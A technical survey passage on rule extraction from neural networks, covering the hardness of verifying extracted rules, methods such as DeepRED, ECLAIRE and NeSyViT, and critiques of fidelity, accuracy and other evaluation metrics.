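Lal and Mithal tested the method on four public datasets, using networks with two hidden layers of six and three units. They also made a shorter version of each rule set, keeping only the rules that apply to at least one training example. For comparison, they used a simplified TREPAN that learns from the network's outputs on the training examples but generates no queries of its own. The rule counts include only rules for "yes", and any input that no rule covers gets a "no".

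| | Adult income | Contraception | Nursery | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible inputs | 108,864 | 18,432 | 12,960 | 1,728 |
| Rules in the full set | 12,802 | 2,064 | 280 | 182 |
| Rules in the short set | 553 | 134 | 242 | 163 |
| Fidelity of the short set | 99.2% | 95.9% | 98.5% | 94.5% |
| Fidelity of the short set where the network was wrong | 98.2% | 93.3% | 53.1% | 53.8% |
| Fidelity of simplified TREPAN where the network was wrong | 85.5% | 90.4% | 87.5% | 38.5% |

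On the income data, dropping more than 12,000 rules lowered fidelity by less than one percentage point. Lal and Mithal conclude that users can prune the rule sets safely, but the figures for the network's errors on Nursery and Cars don't support this. On Nursery, removing 38 of the 280 rules left a set that reproduced only about half of the network's mistakes. These percentages are probably based on few cases, since the ones for Cars are what 13 errors would give. But they suggest that pruning has a real drawback for a reviewer, because a rule without support in the training data can be the one that explains an error on new data.

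The experiments provide little evidence about larger problems. The problems tested have at most 108,864 possible inputs, so a program could also reach 100% fidelity by running the network on every input and listing the outputs. The full rule sets are not always compact. The one for the income data has seven times as many rules as the training data has distinct "yes" cases. The method considers the features in a fixed order, which speeds up the merging but can split one general rule into several narrower ones.

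### Why checking a rule is hard

One could take a short rule from any extraction method and check it against the network instead of translating the whole network. Wurm (2025) proves in the preprint *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* that checking an interval, oblique or M-of-N rule against a ReLU network is co-NP-complete.

A yes/no problem belongs to the class co-NP if every "no" comes with evidence that a computer can check quickly. Here the question is whether a rule holds for every input, so the evidence for "no" is a counterexample. Wurm's proof uses the counterexample's activation pattern and a list of the linear conditions it meets, rather than its exact coordinates. Once these are given, all the constraints are linear, so linear programming can quickly confirm that such an input exists. There is no equally obvious evidence for a "yes".

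"Complete" means the problem is at least as hard as every other problem in the class. Nobody knows an algorithm that solves such a problem quickly in all cases, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

To show that checking rules is this hard, Wurm converts a known hard problem, 3SAT, into a question about a rule. A 3SAT problem is a logical formula such as

(A or B or C) and (not A or not B or C)

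Each bracket, called a clause, joins three variables or their negations with "or". The problem is whether some choice of true and false makes every clause true. The corresponding network has these parts:

1. Each variable has an input x between 0 and 1, where a value above 0.5 represents "true".
2. Two values represent the variable and its negation. They are 2x − 1 and 1 − 2x, each cut off below 0 and above 1, which takes a few ReLU units. At most one of the two is positive.
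3. For each clause, the network adds up the three corresponding values and cuts the total off at 1.
4. The output adds up the clause values, subtracts the number of clauses minus one, and applies a ReLU. It reaches 1 only if every clause value is 1.

With A true and B and C false, both clause values in the example are 1 and the output is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. The rule "if every input is between 0 and 1, then the output is below 1" is false here because the formula has a solution. In general, the rule is true exactly when the formula has no solution. The network is only slightly larger than the formula, so a program that could quickly check any rule could also quickly solve any 3SAT problem.

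The same construction shows why finding the shortest rule set is hard. If the network answers "yes" when its output reaches 1, a formula without a solution gives a network whose shortest rule set is "always no". A fast method for finding the shortest rule set would therefore also solve 3SAT quickly. This kind of hardness result is usually credited to Golea (1996), in *On the complexity of rule extraction from neural networks and network-querying*, a technical report that preceded Wurm's preprint by almost thirty years.

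These worst-case results rule out a method that is guaranteed to check every network quickly, unless 3SAT can also be solved quickly. However, the network built from a 3SAT formula is artificial, and a trained network of the same size may be much easier to check.

### What a finite rule set can determine

Wurm also proves that if a ReLU network obeys a finite set of interval, oblique and M-of-N rules, and its function is not constant, then another ReLU network obeys the same rules but computes a different function. Such rules therefore cannot determine a non-constant network's numerical function, however much computing time is available.

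For example, the ReLU majority network outputs s − 1 between s = 1 and s = 2, so one true rule is "if 1.2 ≤ s ≤ 1.4, then 0.2 ≤ y ≤ 0.4". A second network could obey the same rule but output 0.35 instead of 0.3 at s = 1.3, returning to the original line at 1.2 and 1.4. Narrower rules leave less room for such a difference, but any finite number of them leaves some.

The general proof uses a small box of inputs in which the output varies and each rule's condition holds either everywhere or nowhere. Rearranging the outputs inside the box makes no rule's conclusion false, because every new output already occurred somewhere in the box.

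This doesn't prevent exact rules for class labels. The rules "if s > 1.5, then yes" and "if s ≤ 1.5, then no" determine the majority network's answer for every input. The bent network gives the same answers, since its output stays below 0.5 throughout the bend. A label is constant on each side of the boundary, so the proof's argument from slope doesn't apply. NN2Rules also determines only the labels.

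The trees by Nguyen and colleagues determine the numerical function because a leaf can contain a formula that links the output to the input, such as y = s − 1. In the rules Wurm considers, the conclusion can mention only the output.

### Verification before and since

Thrun's method proves each extracted rule before accepting it, so it is clearly an earlier attempt at verification, although Wurm knew of none when writing the preprint. The reference list of *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* also includes a work titled *Extracting provably correct rules from artificial neural networks*. Wurm adds a systematic account of how hard it is to check different kinds of rule.

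Researchers in another field, neural-network verification, have also built programs for the same task, including the well-known Reluplex (2017). A verifier takes a network, a condition on the input and a condition on the output, and tries to prove that every input meeting the first condition produces an output meeting the second. Together, the two conditions form a rule in the sense used here, although it usually comes from an engineer's requirements instead of an extraction method.

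Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report on a yearly contest between such programs. One set of test problems, from Collins Aerospace, includes properties that the company's engineers call "if-then", which have the same form as an extracted interval rule. If certain sensor readings lie within given ranges, the network's estimate of a component's remaining life must lie within an expected range.

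The winning program, α,β-CROWN, calculates limits on each unit's activation and, where these are too loose, splits the problem into cases and tightens the limits in each. Validity interval analysis with splitting works in broadly the same way, but α,β-CROWN is newer, runs on graphics processors and has much better ways of choosing and combining limits. NeuralSAT, which came second, uses methods from programs that solve logical formulas. When a combination of on and off units leads to a contradiction, it records the combination so that it can skip it later.

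One entrant, SobolBox, reports that a property holds if its sampling and local searches find no violation. Its developer describes such results as "high-confidence but unsound", meaning they are strong test results but not proofs. The contest deducts 150 points for a wrong result and awards 10 for a correct one.

The 2025 problems included networks with about 100 parameters (weights and biases) and one with 138 million. Some examples are:

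| Task | Parameters | Inputs that can vary |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 |
| Remaining life of aircraft components | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 |
| Image classification with small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 |
| Image classification, CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000–67 million | 2 |
| Image classification, VGGNet16 | 138 million | about 150,000 |

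These are the sizes of the networks that research groups and companies proposed as problems, and a program can run out of time on any of them. Size is a poor guide to difficulty. Some of the VGGNet16 problems change only a single pixel, which leaves most of the network's units fixed on or off. The vision transformers are much smaller, but their proposers made them shallow and narrow because this type of network is hard to verify.

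An extracted rule can be harder to check than these image problems because it usually covers a much wider range of inputs. In the transformer problems, each pixel value can change by at most 1/255 of its full range, while the robot-arm rule leaves three of the five joints completely free. Over a wider range, many more units can switch between on and off, so a verifier may have to examine far more cases. A network small enough to verify for small changes to one image may therefore still be too large to verify for a rule meant to cover a substantial share of all inputs.

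## Deep networks and the use of extracted rules in reasoning

An exact rule can still be useless to a symbolic reasoner, a program that derives new facts by combining rules with known facts. Examples include expert systems and programs in the logic language Prolog. According to *Think-Verify-Revise* (2026), which presents a reasoner for images, such a program needs symbols, rules that connect them, and "groundings" that define what each symbol means.

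### What a reasoner needs from a rule set

A reasoner can chain the rules "if a patient has a fever and a rash, measles is possible" and "if measles is possible, isolate the patient" because the conclusion of the first is the condition of the second. This works only if "measles is possible" means the same in both. If the phrase labels a hidden unit, and further training makes that unit respond to any rash, the program would isolate patients with allergic rashes, and the rules would not show why. The labelled units in KBANN's networks can change meaning in this way.

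The rules must also not contradict each other. For example, the rules "if x₁ = 1, answer yes" and "if x₂ = 0, answer no" both apply to the input (1, 0, 1). In classical logic, every statement follows from a contradiction, while a Prolog program would return both answers. Rules from a single decision tree cannot conflict, because each input follows only one path. In a large set of chained rules, finding an input that causes a conflict can be as hard as 3SAT.

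Rules that never conflict still lose reliability in a chain. If five chained rules are each right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, all five are right with a probability of

0.95⁵ ≈ 0.774

or about 77%. For ten rules the figure is 60%. To reach 95% with five rules, each would have to be right about 99% of the time. But rules from one network may well fail on related cases. If all five fail on the same cases, the chain is right 95% of the time, and if they never fail on the same case, 75%. The reliability of each rule therefore doesn't determine that of the chain, which needs a test of its own.

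### Layer by layer with DeepRED

Extracting rules from a deep network one layer at a time also produces a chain, with one link per layer. Zilke, Loza Mencía and Janssen (2016), in *DeepRED*, extended CRED, a method by Sato and Tsukimoto for networks with one hidden layer. Their program handles one class at a time:

1. Run the training examples through the network and record the activation of every unit.
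2. Train a decision tree with C4.5 to predict the network's answer from the last hidden layer. Each path to the class becomes a rule, such as "if h₂ > 0.5 and h₁ ≤ 0.6, then class 1".
3. For each condition in these rules, train another tree that predicts from the layer before whether the condition holds.
4. Continue backwards until all conditions refer to the inputs.
5. Starting at the output, replace each condition with the rules for it. After each layer, delete impossible rules and redundant conditions.

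The exclusive-or network from the section on sensitivity analysis shows the substitution. Its output is on if h₁ > 0.5 ("at least one") and h₂ ≤ 0.5 ("not both"). The trees for these two conditions give two rules each:

- h₁ > 0.5 if x₁ = 1, or if x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1;
- h₂ ≤ 0.5 if x₁ = 0, or if x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.

Substitution produces 2 × 2 = 4 combinations. Two of them require x₁ to be both 0 and 1, so the program deletes them. The other two are the correct rules, "x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0" and "x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1".

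The number of combinations grows quickly with depth. Suppose every condition needs four rules with three conditions each. A rule with three conditions then becomes 4³ = 64 rules with up to nine conditions. One layer further back, each of these becomes up to 4⁹ = 262,144 rules, so the total can reach almost 17 million. Deleting impossible rules helps, but the program has to generate them first.

Zilke and colleagues tested DeepRED on five networks, varying the tree settings, the amount of data and the pruning. They stopped any run that used more than 10,000 MB of memory or took longer than 24 hours.

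| Task | Units per layer | Runs | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, "1" or not | 784-10-5-2 | 21 | 4 |
| Letters, one class against the rest | 16-40-30-26 | 36 | 26 |
| Artificial data I | 5-10-5-2 | 36 | 11 |
| Artificial data II | 5-10-5-2 | 36 | 23 |
| Parity of eight inputs | 8-8-4-4-2-2-2 | 12 | 12 |

About 46% of the runs failed, mostly because they ran out of memory during the substitution. The pruning removed the least important inputs before extraction, as long as the network's accuracy didn't fall by more than 5% or 10%. DeepRED could not process the digit network without pruning, but with the 10% limit, the rules extracted from that network were much less faithful.

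DeepRED was compared with a single C4.5 tree trained on the network's answers. DeepRED's best rules were better on the first artificial dataset, where the correct answer depends on comparisons between inputs, such as x₃ > x₄. The single tree did much better on the second dataset, which a tree can describe easily.

DeepRED has its largest advantage on the parity task, where the network must tell whether an odd number of eight inputs are on. Given 150 of the 256 possible input combinations, DeepRED extracted rules that matched the network completely, while the single tree never did better than chance. DeepRED did better because the hidden layers combine the inputs in small groups, so it needs to see every combination within a group but not every combination of all eight. However, Zilke and colleagues built this network by hand, and a trained network may not divide the problem into such groups.

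The perfect rule set has 128 rules with eight conditions each, for a total of 1,024 conditions. Most of that length comes from the substitution. Parity takes seven exclusive-or steps, and two two-condition rules can define each step, so 14 chained rules with 28 conditions in total would be enough. But those rules would refer to hidden units, and a reasoner could use them only if someone could say what the units mean.

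### ECLAIRE

Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik (2021), in *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks*, avoid the multiplication by replacing whole conditions instead of their parts. Their method, ECLAIRE, trains a tree for each hidden layer that predicts the network's answer directly from that layer. For each resulting rule, such as "if h₁ > 0.5 and h₂ ≤ 0.5, then yes", it marks the training examples that meet the complete condition. A second tree learns to predict these marks from the inputs. In the exclusive-or example, this tree would give the two correct rules at once, with no impossible combinations to delete. Because ECLAIRE translates each layer's rules directly into conditions on the inputs, errors do not pass from one layer to the next.

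The table compares ECLAIRE with an updated DeepRED and a single decision tree trained on the network's outputs. The figures are averages over five splits of the data.

| Task | Fidelity: DeepRED | Fidelity: ECLAIRE | Fidelity: single tree | Rules: DeepRED | Rules: ECLAIRE | Rules: single tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive or, with eight irrelevant inputs | 88.1% | 91.4% | 53.0% | 9,150 | 87 | 1 |
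| Breast cancer, immunohistochemical subtype | 92.3% | 94.7% | 93.0% | 4,141 | 48 | 22 |
| Breast cancer, tumour type | 89.3% | 89.4% | 89.3% | 599 | 30 | 13 |
| Particle physics, MAGIC | 81.0% | 87.4% | 85.4% | 5,143 | 396 | 58 |
| Particle physics, MiniBooNE | 86.4% | 94.6% | 94.1% | 263 | 1,485 | 151 |
| Letters, 26 classes | 4.1% | 55.7% | 60.3% | 16,203 | 1,219 | 468 |

ECLAIRE improves on DeepRED. It extracted rules from the MiniBooNE network, which has five hidden layers, in about 49 minutes on a laptop, while DeepRED took longer and produced less faithful rules. The exclusive-or result shows that hidden layers can help when the network is trained rather than built by hand.

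ECLAIRE's advantage over a single tree is much smaller on real data. It gains at most 2 percentage points of fidelity, with two to ten times as many rules, and does worse than the tree on the letters. Adding the inputs as one of the layers raised its fidelity on the letters to 64.7%, but the rules still disagree with the network in more than a third of cases. The tumour-type results are little help in judging any of the methods, because 91.3% of the patients belong to one class and the network itself is right only 91.2% of the time.

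Several of ECLAIRE's rules can also apply to the same input and give different conclusions, a problem that fidelity doesn't show. ECLAIRE chooses between the conclusions by majority vote, but a logic program that treats each rule as a true statement would derive all of them. The voting procedure is therefore part of the model and has to accompany the rules. Combining rule sets requires the same care, as in REM, a method by Liò and colleagues that joins rules from deep networks with rules from other kinds of model.

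### Concepts instead of pixels

Rules about pixels are of little use even when they are faithful to the network. In a photo of a tomato, a condition such as "the pixel in row 112, column 80 is brighter than 0.6" may stop being true when the camera moves slightly, even though the photo still shows the same tomato. Rules about text have a similar problem because language models divide text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The token "bank" can mean the side of a river or a financial business, and a fragment such as "ing" means little by itself.

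*Exploring layerwise decision making in DNNs* (2022) considers it too slow to extend CRED to several layers when inputs have many features, as images do. Instead, it trains a small tree for each layer and uses heatmaps to link the tree to the image. *Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving* (2022), a survey, recommends extracting rules from the features that the network computes in its intermediate layers. These rules describe only the last part of the network, and the features in their conditions still need names.

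El Mekkaoui and colleagues point out that networks usually spread each concept over many units, and that each unit takes part in many concepts. A single hidden unit therefore often can't provide a concept to use in a rule, so some recent methods look for the concepts first and write the rules afterwards.

NeSyViT does this for vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and exchange information between them. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), the method works as follows:

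1. It removes the network's final classification layer and adds a new layer of concept units.
2. It trains this layer with penalties that keep most units off and push the others towards clear yes/no values.
3. It extracts rules from the concept units to the classes.
4. It finds the images that activate each unit most, marks where the network's attention lies, and compares these areas with outlines of objects that people have already labelled.

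If the areas for a unit mostly fall on beaks, the unit gets the name "beak." A unit that responds to something nobody has outlined gets either no reliable name or a misleading one. The program tries the rules from top to bottom, so a lower rule applies only if the earlier ones don't. Anyone copying a lower rule into another rule set would have to add the condition that the earlier rules don't apply. Because the new layer makes this a partly retrained network, the rules describe how the retrained network classifies images rather than how the original did.

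Other recent systems get rules from a vision-language model, which can process images and write text. In *Concept-RuleNet* (2025), such a model lists visual attributes of the training images, and the system builds rules from these attributes and checks new images for them. *Think-Verify-Revise* asks the model to write logical rules using a fixed list of predicates, each defined by a small program. These predefined symbols suit a reasoner. But the rules are a model's output, not a description of its weights, so they don't explain how that model classifies an image by itself.

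### Rules for attention features in a language model

*Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) starts from the model's weights. It studies the attention heads of GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers, 144 heads and about 124 million parameters. At each token, a head assigns attention weights that sum to 1 to that token and the earlier ones, then adds up information from them in proportion to those weights.

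To describe what goes into and comes out of a head, they used sparse autoencoders. These are additional networks that rewrite a set of activations as a sum of a few features from a large collection. The rules state which pairs of input features switch an output feature on or off. They take three forms:

- **Skip-gram rules**: a pattern such as "Toronto … speaks" turns the feature for "English" on.
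- **Absence rules**: a pattern such as "Montreal … speaks" suppresses the feature.
- **Counting rules**: the result depends on which pattern occurs more often.

Absence and counting rules arise because the tokens compete for attention. Suppose that, at the word "speaks", Toronto and Vancouver each have an attention score of 2 and contribute +1 to "English", while Montreal has a score of 3 and contributes −0.5. The attention weights are proportional to e² = 7.39 and e³ = 20.09. Ignoring all other tokens, the totals are:

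| Cities before "speaks" | Total | Feature |
|---|---|---|
| Toronto | 1 | on |
| Toronto, Montreal | 0.269 − 0.366 = −0.097 | off |
| Toronto, Vancouver, Montreal | 0.424 − 0.288 = 0.136 | on |

A person who looked only at texts that activate the feature would probably notice Toronto and Vancouver but miss the effect of Montreal.

For each output feature, the program selected 100 input features that promote it and paired each of these inputs with the 100 features that attend to it most strongly. It then ranked the resulting 10,000 pairs by their weights or by their effect on the output feature. Friedman and colleagues sampled 100 features per head and found that about 100 skip-gram rules describe most of them well. Features in later layers needed more rules, and the rules still described them less accurately. Even in the first layer, over a quarter of the features had absence rules, but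 the researchers isolated only a few examples of counting rules.

The test was easier than predicting activation in ordinary text because, for each feature, it used the 100 passages with the strongest activation and 100 random passages with none. If a set of rules detects 90% of active cases and gives a false alarm in 10% of inactive ones, 90% of its "on" predictions are correct on this balanced test. If the feature is active at only 1% of positions in real text, about 8% of the "on" predictions there are correct.

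The rules also cover only a small part of the model's behaviour. They predict whether one feature of one attention head is active, not which word the model will produce, and the method does not describe the feed-forward layers between the attention layers. In the first layer, the conditions are recognisable tokens. For example, one feature responds to "If … then". But the output features have no formal definition, so a reasoner could determine when a feature is active but not what its activation means.

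### Compiling extracted rules into a logic model

Clinical measurements are easier to turn into rules because they already have names. *From MLPs to Logic* (Alsowail, Ho and Mackie, 2026) uses them in a pipeline that starts with an ordinary trained network. The extraction program PSyKE fits a decision tree to the network's outputs and writes the tree as Prolog rules. The researchers then select some of the rules and compile them into a new network with NeuralLog, a logic language that runs on neural-network software.

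In the compiled network, a comparison such as "mean radius > 16" outputs 1 or 0. Multiplying the outputs of several comparisons gives "and". For two rules with outputs a and b that predict the same class, a + b − ab gives "or". The compiled network can therefore give only answers that the rules support.

| | Breast cancer | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the original network | 94% | 77% |
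| Accuracy of all extracted rules | 89% (14 rules) | 72% (31 rules) |
| Accuracy of the selected rules | 92% (4 rules) | 73% (8 rules) |

To choose the rules, they compared three approaches. One removed each rule, pair and triple of rules in turn from the breast-cancer rule set, which took 469 trials. Removing one of the rules lowered the accuracy from 89% to 36%, while removing one of the triples raised it to 92%. Another approach ranked rules by the importance of the inputs they use, which reduced the diabetes accuracy to 66%. The final rule sets in the table came from Shapley values, which average how much each rule adds to different combinations of the others.

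The gain from selection is weak evidence because the breast-cancer trials appear to have used the same held-out cases as the final test. The accuracies reported for the trials all correspond to whole numbers of patients out of 171, which is 30% of the 569 cases. The rise from 89% to 92% is also only about five patients.

Alsowail and colleagues sometimes call the translation "exact", but the word applies only to the step from the tree to the compiled rules. They define fidelity between the tree and the original network but don't report a value. If all accuracies refer to the same cases, the four breast-cancer rules could agree with the network on anywhere from 86% to 98% of patients, and the eight diabetes rules on 50% to 96%. The compiled network is guaranteed to follow its own rules, but that guarantee doesn't extend to the network a hospital may already be using.

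The extracted rules also seem to have lost their original order. One of the 14 breast-cancer rules tests only a measure of texture, and another tests only a fractal dimension. If both were complete paths through one tree, they would share their first test, so they probably came from an ordered list in which earlier rules take precedence. Without that order, a patient can meet the conditions for both "benign" and "malignant", which would explain why removing a rule can improve the result.

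The experiments also don't test chaining, because every rule leads directly from measurements to a diagnosis. The researchers describe the compiled comparisons as differentiable, but a value that jumps from 0 to 1 has a slope of zero everywhere except at the jump. Ordinary gradient training therefore couldn't adjust the limits after compilation.

### Networks trained to be read as formulas

Another option is to change the network until it is easy to read. González, Loza Mencía and Fürnkranz (2017) retrain an existing deep network for this purpose in *Re-Training Deep Neural Networks to Facilitate Boolean Concept Extraction*. Leandro (2026) goes further in *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* and trains networks whose weights are a logical formula. Such a formula needs no fidelity score if every unit translates exactly, but it can't explain a different network trained in the ordinary way.

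In Łukasiewicz logic, statements can be true to any degree from 0 to 1:

- not x = 1 − x
- x and y = max(0, x + y − 1)
- x or y = min(1, x + y)

Leandro's units compute a weighted sum plus a bias, then set results below 0 to 0 and results above 1 to 1. Every weight must be −1, 0 or 1. A unit with p positive and n negative weights computes "and" if its bias is 1 − p, and "or" if its bias is n. In both cases, it negates the inputs with a weight of −1.

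A unit with three inputs, each with weight 1, computes "all three" if its bias is −2 and "at least one" if its bias is 0. With a bias of −1, it computes the majority vote on binary inputs, which fits neither pattern. The extraction program splits such a unit into units with two inputs and chooses the closest match. One candidate, "(x₁ or x₂) and x₃", is wrong for (1, 1, 0) and right for the other seven inputs. The extracted formula can therefore be inexact even when all the network's weights are exact integers.

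Leandro compared three ways of forcing the weights to integers on six datasets, with ten runs each. Only one run on one of the MONK's problems produced a formula in which every unit translated exactly. It has the form

not (body shape or jacket colour)

and is 97.2% accurate. The formula doesn't name the shape or the colour, but the task's definition suggests "octagonal" and "blue". Leandro attributes the remaining 2.8% of errors to noise in the data. However, the definition also accepts robots with a green jacket and a sword, and exactly 12 of the 432 robots qualify only in this way. Twelve is 2.8% of 432, so the formula has probably missed half of the rule.

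Typical results were much worse. The same training method averaged 71% on this problem, and the best average on any of the six datasets was also 71%. On the MONK's problem where Dancey's ordinary network classified every robot correctly, the best average was 60%.

For heart disease, Leandro presents a formula with five medical measurements and reports 85% accuracy on 61 test patients. This conflicts with the main results, where all ten runs of the same training method scored 60%, about what a network would score by always answering "healthy". The formula can illustrate how a doctor might check a calculation by hand, but it is poor evidence that the method works on medical data.

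Degrees of truth also limit how many conditions such formulas can usefully join. Joining five conditions that are each true to degree 0.95 gives 5 × 0.95 − 4 = 0.75. Joining ten that are each true to degree 0.9 gives 0, so a patient who almost meets every condition counts the same as one who meets none.

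## How extracted rules are scored and why no standard exists

Lal and Mithal judged their rules mainly by fidelity, Leandro reported accuracy, and Towell and Shavlik reported both. Such results are hard to compare, although researchers have had a common list of criteria since 1995.

### The four criteria

The list comes from the survey by Andrews, Diederich and Tickle. Nine years later, Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, still called it the prevailing framework for judging extracted rules. It has four criteria:

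- fidelity, or agreement with the network;
- accuracy, or agreement with the correct answers;
- consistency, which holds if the rules extracted after different training sessions classify the test cases in the same way;
- comprehensibility, for which researchers count the rules and the conditions in each rule.

A useless rule set can score well on several of these measures. The rule "always answer no" is as short as a rule can be, and it gives the same answers after every training session. If only 5% of cases are "yes", it is also 95% accurate.

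Consistency can conflict with fidelity. Suppose a hospital trains its network twice from different random weights, and the two networks disagree on 8 of 100 patients. If each network's extracted rules match it completely, the two sets of rules also disagree on those 8 patients and agree on only 92%. A method can raise that figure only by describing at least one of the networks less faithfully. A researcher looking for regularities in the disease might accept this, because a real regularity should survive retraining. But someone checking one particular network has no reason to want its rules to match those of another.

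The counts used to score comprehensibility depend on the form of the rules. A single "10 of 20" rule, for example, replaces 184,756 ordinary ones (see the section on weight-based methods). The counts also measure only length, and finding out whether people understand the rules requires testing the rules with people.

### Where the network is wrong

Zhou noticed a conflict between fidelity and accuracy in the results for his own method, REFNE. One configuration produced rules with high fidelity and moderate accuracy, while another produced the reverse. The four criteria gave him no reason to prefer either.

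The conflict arises wherever the network is wrong. On a yes/no question, a rule set can give the network's wrong answer, which costs accuracy, or the correct answer, which costs fidelity. Suppose that a network classifies 90 of 100 test cases correctly. A rule set agrees with it on a of these 90 cases and copies c of its 10 errors. Then:

fidelity = (a + c) / 100

accuracy = (a + 10 − c) / 100

Each copied error adds one percentage point to fidelity and subtracts one from accuracy. The two measures sum to (2a + 10)/100, which is at most 190%, so no rule set can reach 100% on both. In general, their sum cannot exceed 100% plus the network's accuracy.

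| Rule set | Agreement on the 90 correct answers | Copied errors, out of 10 | Fidelity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 10 | 100% | 90% |
| B | 90 | 5 | 95% | 95% |
| C | 90 | 0 | 90% | 100% |
| D | 80 | 10 | 90% | 80% |

Correcting the ten mistakes that rule set D makes where the network is right would improve both its fidelity and its accuracy. The dilemma applies fully only to rule sets such as A, B and C, which make no such mistakes. Zhou notes that many researchers have extracted rules more accurate than the network. Raising the fidelity of such rules to 100% would lower their accuracy to the network's level.

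Zhou proposes separating two aims. Rule extraction "using" neural networks aims for an accurate and readable classifier, and the network is only a tool. Fidelity is then irrelevant, and C is the best of the four rule sets. Rule extraction "for" neural networks aims to understand how the network works, which makes A the best set and accuracy irrelevant. Rules more accurate than the network are even undesirable here, because they don't show what the network does. Zhou considers the readable classifier the main aim, because he thinks a network is worth using only where it predicts better than other methods.

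This separation settles which REFNE configuration to choose, but ignoring accuracy would deprive a reviewer of useful information. Rule sets C and D have the same fidelity, although C reproduces none of the network's errors and D reproduces all of them. Their accuracy tells them apart. For a yes/no question, the share of all cases on which the rules copy an error follows from three figures that papers often publish:

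copied errors = (network's error rate + fidelity − accuracy of the rules) / 2

For C this gives (10 + 90 − 100)/2 = 0, and for D, (10 + 90 − 80)/2 = 10. The original TREPAN experiments all had two possible answers, so the formula also works for them if the published averages refer to the same test cases.

| | Heart disease | Promoters | Protein coding | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity of TREPAN | 94.1% | 85.7% | 92.4% | 95.9% |
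| Error rate of the network | 15.5% | 9.4% | 5.9% | 7.8% |
| Share of the network's errors that TREPAN copied | 90% | 40% | 58% | 83% |

The trees for heart disease and protein coding differ by less than two percentage points in fidelity, but the heart-disease tree reproduces nine in ten of its network's errors, while the protein-coding tree reproduces fewer than six in ten.

### Five extractors on 15 datasets

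Vilone and Longo's comparison is one of the broadest tests of extraction methods. They trained networks with two hidden layers on 15 public datasets, each with 12,330 to 581,012 cases, and extracted rules from each network with TREPAN, C4.5Rule-PANE, REFNE, RxREN and RxNCM. RxREN removes the inputs that the network hardly needs. For each remaining input, it uses the cases the network gets wrong without that input to find the range of values that goes with each class. RxNCM is a variant that also uses correctly classified cases to set these ranges.

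They scored every rule set on eight metrics:

| Metric | What it measures | Best value |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Share of cases that at least one rule covers | 1 |
| Correctness | Share of cases that the rules classify correctly, here called accuracy | 1 |
| Fidelity | Share of cases on which the rules and the network agree | 1 |
| Robustness | How well the rules' answers withstand slight noise in the inputs | 1 |
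| Number of rules | Size of the rule set | Low |
| Average rule length | Conditions per rule | Low |
| Fraction of classes | Share of the possible answers that at least one rule gives | 1 |
| Fraction overlap | Average share of cases that a pair of rules both cover | 0 |

Vilone and Longo did not measure consistency across training sessions. They trained each network five times but extracted rules only from the version with the highest validation accuracy.

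The results on the Adult data, where the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, show how far the methods differ:

| Extractor | Rules | Conditions per rule | Fidelity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4.5Rule-PANE | 1,152 | 16.5 | 97.9% | 81.1% |
| REFNE | 822 | 2.0 | 47.7% | 47.5% |
| TREPAN | 9 | 4.6 | 90.0% | 81.0% |
| RxREN | 4 | 1.0 | 69.7% | 75.2% |
| RxNCM | 2 | 1.0 | 29.9% | 24.4% |

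C4.5Rule-PANE's rules contain about 19,000 conditions in total, while TREPAN's contain 41. C4.5Rule-PANE's fidelity is eight percentage points higher, but its accuracy is almost the same. TREPAN's nine rules are therefore clearly better for someone who wants a readable classifier, though the length may not matter to someone who wants to reproduce the network's answers in another program.

Both of RxNCM's rules cover every person in the data and predict the same class, so the rule set predicts that class for everyone. Always predicting the other class would raise fidelity from 29.9% to 70.1%. The rule set is the shortest of the five, but it doesn't show which people the network treats differently.

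To find out whether any extractor was better overall, Vilone and Longo used the Friedman test. For each dataset, the test ranks the five extractors on each of the eight metrics and adds up each extractor's ranks. With k extractors, n metrics and rank totals R₁ to R_k, the test statistic is

12 / (n · k · (k + 1)) · (R₁² + … + R_k²) − 3n(k + 1)

The statistic is 0 if all five extractors have the same total, 24. It increases as the totals differ more, and a large value is unlikely to arise by chance.

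On 14 of the 15 datasets, the differences were not significant at the 5% level. The exception was a dataset on credit-card defaults, where REFNE ranked lowest and the p-value was 3.3%. Even that is weak evidence, because if the extractors were equally good and the 15 tests were independent, there would be a 54% chance of at least one p-value below 5%. Vilone and Longo concluded that no method is always superior. They also report a single test over all the datasets, with a statistic of −1,414. A Friedman statistic cannot be negative, so this result must contain a mistake.

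Failing to find a difference does not show that the extractors are equally good. The test combines metrics that favour opposite kinds of rule set, so an extractor that ranks first on fidelity and last on size ends up in the middle. On fidelity alone, C4.5Rule-PANE ranks first on all 15 datasets and TREPAN ranks second on 11. Applying the Friedman test to the published fidelity figures, with the datasets in place of the metrics, gives a statistic of about 42, and the probability of such a value arising by chance is below one in a million. The finding that no method is superior therefore depends on giving all eight metrics equal weight.

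Some of the metrics also give top scores to empty rule sets. In the Chess dataset, the task is to predict how many moves White needs to win from an endgame position. REFNE produced no rules for it, because the few candidates it found fell below the fidelity threshold of 50%. Its fidelity was 0, but its robustness was a perfect 1.0 because there were no predictions for noise to change. An empty set also has the lowest possible number of rules, rule length and overlap, so it gets the best possible value on four of the eight metrics. C4.5Rule-PANE, by contrast, produced 24,769 rules for 28,056 positions, yet agreed with the network on only 33% of the positions.

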